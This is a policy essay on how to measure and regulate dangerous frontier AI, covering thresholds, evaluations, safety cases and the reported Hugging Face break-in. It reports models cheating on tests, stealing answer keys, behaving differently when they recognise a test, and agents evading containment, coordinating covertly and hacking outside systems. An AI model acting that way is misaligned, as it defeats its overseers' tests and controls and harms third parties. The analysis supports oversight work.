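OpenAI has suggested shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that perplexity is the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Developers can track perplexity throughout training and often predict it beforehand, which they cannot do with a test of weapon-making. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses.

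But perplexity is still a proxy of capability. Developers would have to measure it on the same text in the same way, or their figures would not be comparable. Further training and better tools can also make a model much more useful to a hacker without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

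## Whether a dangerous AI capability can be measured in time

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, largely accepts these objections to perplexity, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, because those figures come from its internal code.

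Testing a model on dangerous tasks is more direct, but it still gives weaker evidence than the older regimes rely on. A nuclear contractor can measure radioactivity in curies, and a drug company can count heart attacks. An AI tester has to use one version's results on some tasks to judge what people could do with the model over the following months.

### What testers manage to bring out

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do. They might rewrite the instructions, give the model software tools, let it try many times or train it on similar tasks. If it still fails, the testers cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacks the ability or they haven't found the right approach.

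METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the leading companies promise tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, usually during training and both before and after release. But in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no team, however skilled, will find everything that internet users find after release, so companies should set their thresholds low enough to allow for what the tests miss.

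The Department of Energy deals with a similar problem at nuclear facilities whose stock varies, and it makes contractors count the largest amount they will hold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an equivalent for AI. The developer would allow for a year of improvements to prompts and supporting software, and for further training equal to about a tenth of the original computation. If improvements went beyond this allowance, the developer would have to assess the model again. That could work for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but not for one that anyone can download, because the developer would have no way of knowing how much training other people had added.

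### How the scoring rule changes the result

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

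| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would represent about a year and a half of progress.

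METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend, and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

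A drug company avoids this problem by choosing its main measure before the trial. METR also set its rule in advance, but the right rule depends on the danger being tested for. If the worry is automated research, it makes sense to score a model that steals the answer as having failed, because it has not shown that it can do the research. If the worry is hacking, getting hold of a hidden answer is evidence of the dangerous ability.

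### When a model recognises the test

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed that some questions looked like a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of several cases in which a model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

The clearest evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They trained models not to pursue hidden aims, or scheme, and saw less covert behaviour afterwards. But the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models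 noticing the test.

Ordinary training may make this worse. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models' reasoning about how they are graded or supervised. According to OpenAI's account of the study, such reasoning increased in o3 and newer models as the company trained them to be more capable, both in games and tests of ability and in tests of good behaviour.

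Most other figures are counts of how often a model's visible reasoning mentions a test. Apollo found such mentions in up to a third of the runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significantly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that examined a model's internals and found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a popular programming test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

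Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had each model say which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

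These scores depend on elicitation too, since questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The scores also show only that models can spot a test when asked, which they might never do unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

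Models do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) put models in control of simulated robots, gave them hazardous tasks, and found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, 24% of its attempts were unsafe, compared with 39% otherwise. But in one case a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured the chemical.

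Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test, and some kinds of misuse became modestly more common. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this could mean the model would behave worse in real use than in tests. It could also mean that suspecting a test helps the model recognise malicious requests, in which case the suspicion would protect people in real use too.

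METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed the bad behaviour and reported it. METR would be more worried if later models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Why more test runs may not help

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers a particular harm, the trial puts an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of that harm, but the bound applies to ordinary use only if the trial resembles it. An AI model's behavior can differ much more between tests and ordinary use, because the model may respond to being tested.

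Suppose a model misbehaves at some rate in real use but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Testers run it 3,000 times and see no bad behaviour. Only the runs in which the model did not recognise the test count as evidence, so the bound gets weaker as recognition becomes more common:

| Tests the model recognises | Runs that count | 95% upper bound on misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
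| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | No bound |

Testers do not know whether the model recognises the test. If it recognises the test every time, they would learn nothing about how it behaves elsewhere, even from a million runs.

Vishwarupe and colleagues make the same point with the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests and whose developer has promised a rate of no more than 10% in real use. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, and the developer has broken its promise even though the model passed the test. They also prove that an average score across tests and real use cannot reveal the gap between them. A model that always behaves well in tests and never in real use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both, so testers have to measure each setting separately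 and compare the results.

When models recognise that they are being tested, the results are less reliable for behaviour than for ability. A model that designs a working cyberattack in a test can design one, whether or not it recognised the test. Recognition matters for tests of ability mainly if the model "sandbags", or deliberately does badly. A capability trigger is therefore more reliable for restricting models that pass a test of a dangerous ability than for clearing models that fail it.

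### From answers on a screen to work in a laboratory

A high score on biology questions does not prove that a model can help someone make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of such help. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, with half in each group.

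The participants worked in a BSL-2 laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. They also had two simpler tasks. They received only the goal and safety training, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group used the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

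| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three main tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group did get further through most of the work, and grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

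The trial does not show that the models were safe. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might be harder than the tasks tested or might be where AI helps most. The estimate of 1.4 does make it unlikely that those models would greatly help people like the participants. But the limit was 1.5 times in the invented example of a regulator facing 20 attackers a year, and the trial cannot show whether the models' effect was above or below that.

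*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI models of about the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full capability.

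The two results are compatible, because a model can explain a method to a beginner who may still contaminate the cells or fail to notice that the model has recommended the wrong DNA. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial on novices could leave out the people a regulator should worry about most.

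Both studies used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then developers had released better models.

### How far below the danger to set the line

Since tests take time and models keep improving, the threshold has to be lower than the level that is actually dangerous. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the developer tests every *t* months, the ability can grow between tests by a factor of

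2^(*t*/*d*).

With a doubling every four months and a test every three, this is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. A model just below the line at one test could be 1.7 times as capable by the next. Suppose a model became dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours. The line would have to be at 59 hours, and lower still if the developer needed time to analyse the results and prepare safeguards:

| Months between tests | Months to respond | Growth | Where to set the line |
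|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.7 times | 59 hours |
| 3 | 1 | 2 times | 50 hours |
| 6 | 0 | 2.8 times | 35 hours |
| 6 | 3 | 4.8 times | 21 hours |

If abilities were doubling at this speed, Anthropic would therefore have needed a considerably lower threshold when it changed from testing every three months to every six in 2024.

This allows for growth but not for measurement error. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours under its usual scoring rule, but the upper end of the interval was 40 hours, about 3.5 times as high. Allowing for an error of that size as well as three months of growth would put the line at about 17 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below this line under METR's usual rule and far above it under either of the others.

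The calculation assumes steady growth, but a new training method could produce a sudden jump. It also works only for abilities measurable on a scale. Hours of work can double, but it's unclear what it would mean for a model to be twice as good at helping a novice make a weapon.

A developer can avoid some of the guesswork about speed by scheduling tests by the size of the training run instead of by date. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework required tests at least every time "effective compute" doubled, according to the forum post *openai preparedness framework*. Effective compute counts improvements in method as well as computation. Under this rule, a developer that trained faster would have to test more often.

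Testers can also judge whether the next models are likely to be dangerous. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it also asked whether slightly better models of the same kind would be dangerous. It thought this unlikely for the two threats it considered, automated AI research and models that copy themselves beyond human control. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed, METR could then check whether it was an ordinary improvement, with no important change in design or training, and concluded that it was.

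A low threshold restricts models that are not dangerous yet. This is a minor drawback if crossing the threshold means extra filters or more frequent tests, but it would be hard to defend if a developer had to stop work at a sixth of the dangerous level.

### Arguing that a model is safe

Since no single test can establish that a model is safe, some researchers want developers to make the whole argument explicit in a safety case, as British nuclear operators do. Buhl and colleagues divide one into four parts. In their sketch for an AI model, these might look like this:

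- **Objective.** The chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below 1 in 10 million a year.
- **Argument.** The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if someone tries to use it that way.
- **Evidence.** The developer supplies test results, expert opinions on which abilities would be dangerous, and forecasts of later improvements.
- **Scope.** The argument applies only to the stated form of access and safeguards, and expires when the model improves beyond the allowance.

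The reviewer assumes that the model is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer also has to explain why staying below its capability thresholds would keep people safe, which companies may take for granted in their policies. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must instead argue either that its safeguards work or that the model will not use the ability to do harm. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to make such a case reliably for much more dangerous models.

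No test could confirm a risk as low as 1 in 10 million, so the safety case would depend almost entirely on the quality of its argument, as it does for very rare reactor accidents. There is also little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, though most people who work with them think they do.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. A requirement that applies during training gives the developer a chance to act before the model is finished.

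The guidelines address several of the problems above. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and set the levels of recognition that would block a run. The programs that grade a model should not see its reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its thinking. Otherwise, a developer could meet the limit on test recognition with a model that still recognises tests but has stopped mentioning them.

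Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The people responsible for the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he did not know whether this would be enough, but that it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI did all of it.

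### What safety engineers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise most AI safety cases for starting only when the model is finished and relying on testers' failure to find anything wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights confirm only part of this. They want AI developers to start earlier, for instance by changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or by considering the danger of a design that hides a model's reasoning before choosing to build it. They also want developers to keep the safety case up to date until the model goes out of use.

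They also found gaps in published examples. One claimed that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but supported this only with test results and didn't explain why those results were enough. They worry about "paper safety", in which a company uses a document merely to approve what it has already decided. The inquiry into the Nimrod crash found much the same fault.

OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this criticism because it covers decisions during training. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover use of the finished model, whereas Feakins and colleagues want one case for a model's whole life.

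The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because aircraft engineers know which design decisions make an engine safer and by roughly how much, while AI developers often cannot predict what a change in training will do to a model's abilities. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety in AI, though it could still help an investigator find out what went wrong.

### Khlaaf on the nuclear analogy

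Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who later co-wrote *Fission for Algorithms*, accepts only part of the comparison between AI and nuclear power. In her TIME essay *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI needs the same rigour. Nuclear regulators check each part of a plant, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a disaster. She gives the example of a minor software bug that led to the 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States. She argues that developers who cannot prevent present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, are not ready to control larger ones. Engineers already have methods for checking hardware, software and data, and AI companies could start using them.

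But she opposes a general licence for AI. AI systems are built from ordinary hardware and software, so she expects licensing to interfere with computing in general and reserve the technology for a privileged few. She also thinks the analogy exaggerates the danger. Physicists understood how a nuclear catastrophe could happen, whereas she saw no scientific basis for predicting when, if ever, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) would arrive. She accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of inconsistency for proposing licences for future models while calling the EU's AI Act excessive for existing ones.

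Her argument for rigour has held up better than her argument against licensing. A compute threshold can limit licensing to a few very large training runs and exempt ordinary software, though it may still favour rich companies. The claim that the danger is hypothetical has also weakened since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable models. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, and it also supports her warning that ordinary failures of control can grow into serious ones.

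### Licensing before the evidence was good

Regulators and scientists in the older fields also acted before they had good measurements. The AEC licensed reactors before it had a record of accidents, the biologists at Asilomar let most gene-splicing resume before anyone had tested its dangers, and the FDA still lets first trials in people begin on evidence from animals and cells. Containment, or a small and closely watched trial, limited the harm a mistake could do while people learned. AI developers can similarly limit harm without measuring exactly what a model can do. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access because it cannot yet rely on them to behave well, and Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos.

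These limits work only while the developer controls the model. A developer can add a filter to a model on its own computers, but not to copies that other people have already downloaded.

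## At what stage a restriction must apply and whether it can be enforced

Filters, isolation and limits on access protect people only if they are in place before something goes wrong. The older regimes require permission at different moments:

| Activity | First permission | Later permission |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a listed pathogen | Before the laboratory receives it | Before each transfer or restricted experiment |
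| Research that may make a pathogen more dangerous | Before funding | Before resuming, if the result is worse than expected |
| Running a reactor (older route) | Before construction | Before operation |
| Selling a new drug | Before the first human trial | Before sale |

In each case the company or laboratory needs permission before the first step that could seriously hurt people. A tube of *F. tularensis* can infect whoever opens it, so the laboratory must register before the tube arrives. A reactor is harmless until it contains fuel, so the operator needs a license before loading any. The earlier construction permit exists mainly because a finished plant is expensive to change. A new drug cannot harm a patient until someone takes it, so a chemist can make it without permission, but a company needs permission before testing it in people.

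With AI, the first dangerous step depends on the harm. A would-be poisoner cannot use a model until its developer releases it or a thief steals it. But a model that is good at hacking could do damage as soon as the developer gives it software tools, which usually happens during training. A regulator could intervene at four points:

| Stage | What the regulator could examine | What it could still prevent |
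|---|---|---|
| Before training | Size of the run, forecasts, security plans | The creation of a dangerous model |
| During training | A partly trained model and records of its behaviour | Escape, theft, further gains in dangerous abilities |
| Before internal use | The finished model and its access to company systems | Sabotage, or research that speeds up unchecked |
| Before release | The model with its safeguards for customers | Misuse by the public |

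A regulator would have the best evidence just before release, but by then the developer may have been using the model for months. A restriction before training could prevent the most harm, but the regulator would have to base it only on forecasts.

A rule that took effect only at release would also give developers a reason to keep their best models to themselves. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, competition may lead companies to do this even without such a rule. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that a model can be more dangerous inside the company than after release, because staff often use versions that comply with any request and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released product from its users, but for internal use they have only what the company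 tells them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training tasks, each agent (a copy of a model working alone with software tools) was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May one agent left a note for the others in a shared store of software, which gradually became a message board. An internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with the later trouble did not realise how significant this was. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing.

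In the tests, the models had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Some tasks were impossible, and on 8 July an agent stuck on one started a new message board.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the hidden answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had got the answers. On 11 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the grading program. About 700 agents took part in the attack. The program did not check how they had got the answers, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

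Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join it. Others had doubts but went ahead after another agent told them to. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after agents had taken control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

The independent investigation was limited. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that the company supplied. The volume of text meant they had to rely heavily on AI to read it. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so what is known about those comes from OpenAI. The company claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then adjusted its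 monitoring to catch this kind of behaviour, so the comparison probably makes the system look better than it is.

### What a review before release would have missed

A regulator that reviewed only products would have had no reason to look at the main model involved, because OpenAI never meant to release it. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. OpenAI also had safeguards that might have helped, but it used them only for customers. When it later ran similar tests with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, attempts to compromise its systems could fall to less than a hundredth of the earlier rate.

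A review before internal use has a different weakness. A developer has to test a model to find out whether it is safe to use, and in this case the failure happened during the test. Good elicitation of a model's capabilities increases this risk, since it can involve removing safeguards. Drug law deals with the same problem by regulating clinical trials as well as sales. A similar rule for AI would set conditions for the test, such as monitoring, better isolation and a named person who can stop the run.

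Developers could object that this would slow the tests meant to find dangers, or lead companies to do fewer of them. That would be a serious drawback if an official had to approve every test, but a much smaller one if the regulator published standard conditions, as the American biosafety manual does for routine laboratory work.

A duty to stop and report surprises, like the one in the 2026 biology policy, might have helped even more. OpenAI's team saw forbidden internet access about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

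LawAI (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, as well as OpenAI, disclosed serious failures to contain agents that summer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

Existing AI laws vary in how they cover developers' internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper contrast these laws with nuclear and drug regulation, where oversight begins well before release. California requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but these do not include the underlying test results. The EU requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, though a detailed report on the model is due only when it goes on the market. A 2025 federal bill would let the government enforce its rules only against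 systems released outside the company.

Some reformers would go further and make a company offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using the model in its own research. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) doubts that this would work, because customers may never discover what a model does when it has access to a company's training systems. Lorica finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a model helps to build its successor. Anthropic has taken a small voluntary step in that direction by promising to wait 14 days before using a new model for this purpose.

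### How the AI Kill Switch Act is drafted

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict a system or shut it down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

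The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. But HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the law would not cover the break-in, because it began during a test. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The sponsors therefore probably did not have this kind of incident in mind when they wrote the draft.

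The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes this to mean that the bill applies only to systems offered to others, which would exclude OpenAI's research model, but the draft is less clear than that reading suggests.

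However, the condition about offering the technology to others is in the definition of a company, not the definition of a system. On a broader reading, OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells, and the bill then applies to every sufficiently expensive model it runs. This reading makes more sense because a model cannot earn $500 million in the year before its release. If each model had to meet the revenue test separately, every new one would be exempt until at least the following January.

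The exemption for testing is a bigger obstacle. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as something done in a controlled environment, but it does not define structured testing. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a structured test throughout, and the government could reply that the test stopped being controlled once the agents got out. Apart from the exemption, the agents' behaviour fits the draft's description of a loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal the developer did not intend.

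The draft may apply more clearly to what happened in May. Training is not obviously a form of testing, and agents were already evading OpenAI's restrictions during training. If the team's discovery in late May counted as the company becoming aware of an incident, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the break-in. But the government would have needed someone who could see why a few odd messages mattered, and OpenAI's own managers did not see this.

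Congress could settle both questions with a short change to the bill, covering any sufficiently expensive system that a qualifying company runs and exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. California's SB 53 already has a narrower exemption. A developer need not report that a model deceived the developer in a test designed to bring out deception, but the exemption does not cover tests of hacking.

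The House Homeland Security Committee had not acted on the bill by late November. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that House Democrats have meanwhile asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours, though the companies can decline.

### What a government can see

None of these rules would work if developers could train powerful models in secret. Regulators in the older fields rely on something that is hard to hide. Reactors need scarce fuel, research laboratories need suppliers and grants, and drug companies need doctors to prescribe their products and insurers to pay for them. AI developers need computer chips. If a training run takes *C* operations and uses *N* chips that each perform *r* useful operations a second, it lasts

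*C* ÷ (*N* × *r*) seconds.

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about ten weeks. A run of 10^26 operations would take six months on the same chips, or nearly eight years on 1,000 of them.

Sixteen thousand chips need more than 20 megawatts of electricity, enough for a small town, and the largest developers now use far more. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. So a government that watched chip sales and large data centres would probably notice a frontier training run, much as it would notice someone buying reactor fuel. It would still not know what the model could do, and it might miss a developer that spread the work over several sites or rented computers abroad.

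This advantage gets weaker as training methods improve. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Their data ended in 2023, and the pace may have changed since. If it continued, the computation needed after *t* months would be the original amount multiplied by 2^(−*t*/8). Assuming the same H100 chips and a rental price of $2 an hour for each, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would become much easier to train:

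| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7.9 years | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 years | $49 million |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1 year | $17 million |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4 months | $6 million |

After a year the run would cost less than the $100 million in the Kill Switch Act, and after three years it would fall below the EU's compute threshold. A thousand chips fit in an ordinary commercial building. The actual change could be quicker, because newer chips are faster. The largest developers would meanwhile have moved on to more capable models, which a regulator could still see, but a less capable model that can help someone make a weapon would be as dangerous as before.

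### Copies, open weights and foreign developers

Copying a model is far easier than training one. The weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes, so they fit on a portable drive and can be sent over a fast office connection in less than two hours. When compressed, the model runs on one server with eight chips. A thief therefore needs none of the equipment that makes developers visible. RAND did not think companies could yet keep out the most capable state hackers.

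Many developers publish their models' weights. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on its index of general ability. A year earlier it had put the gap at around a year by some measures. These figures may slightly overstate open models' ability, because developers can tune a model to do well on standard tests. In August 2026, though, OpenAI expected open models to match its most capable hacking agents "soon". If the gap is three months, a rule that held back only closed models would delay access to a capability by little more than three months. That delay could still be useful if companies spent it repairing the software that the models can attack.

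Users can also remove safeguards from open models. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without much loss of ability. The Kill Switch Act would not help, because a company cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The draft may not cover a company that only publishes weights, because it refers to technology offered through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism".

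Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The United States could stop American companies from hosting these models and restrict exports of the chips used to train them, but it could not stop people elsewhere from using them. The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that sell in Europe, which gives a large company a reason to comply but matters less to one that gives its model away. Carpenter and Ezell's concern about developers moving abroad is partly out of date, because there are already capable developers abroad.

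### Whether biology answers the problem of copying

Governments regulate pathogens even though they copy themselves, fit in a pocket and can spread without help. Organisms are also becoming easier to recreate from genetic information. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA that cost about $100,000. The select agent programme cannot search every freezer in the country, and dangerous bacteria such as *F. tularensis* also live in wild animals.

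Imperfect enforcement is a weak argument against regulating large AI developers. Biosafety rules are also enforced imperfectly, but they are worth having because most people who work with dangerous pathogens belong to institutions that want to keep their funding and reputation. The same is true of most people who build frontier AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of the best-known companies in the world, and a rule about test conditions would have applied to that company regardless of what developers in China or individuals working at home were doing.

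The comparison is less reassuring about models that people can already download. Scientists published the genome of smallpox in the 1990s, but turning it into a live virus takes a laboratory and rare skills, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights already has the working model. Few people want a pathogen, which could kill them, but millions want a capable model for ordinary purposes, so there will be many more copies to track.

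The closest biological equivalent to publishing a dangerous model's weights would be mailing live cultures to anyone who asked, which the select agent rules forbid. In 1937 the FDA could recover most of the poisonous elixir because Massengill had records of where it had sent the bottles. A developer that publishes weights has no such records, and people who download them can make more copies, so a review of an open model has to come before its release.

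## Who decides, by what standard and by what deadline

A review before release needs a reviewer, a standard and a deadline. In June 2026 the US government held back two families of frontier models, although no law set the standard or the deadline.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals mainly with AI models that are good at hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and to choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached that level. The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those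 partners with the government.

According to the order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order creates no licence, but it leaves agencies with every power Congress has given them in other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On the afternoon of 12 June, the government used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive American technology, to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for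 everyone.

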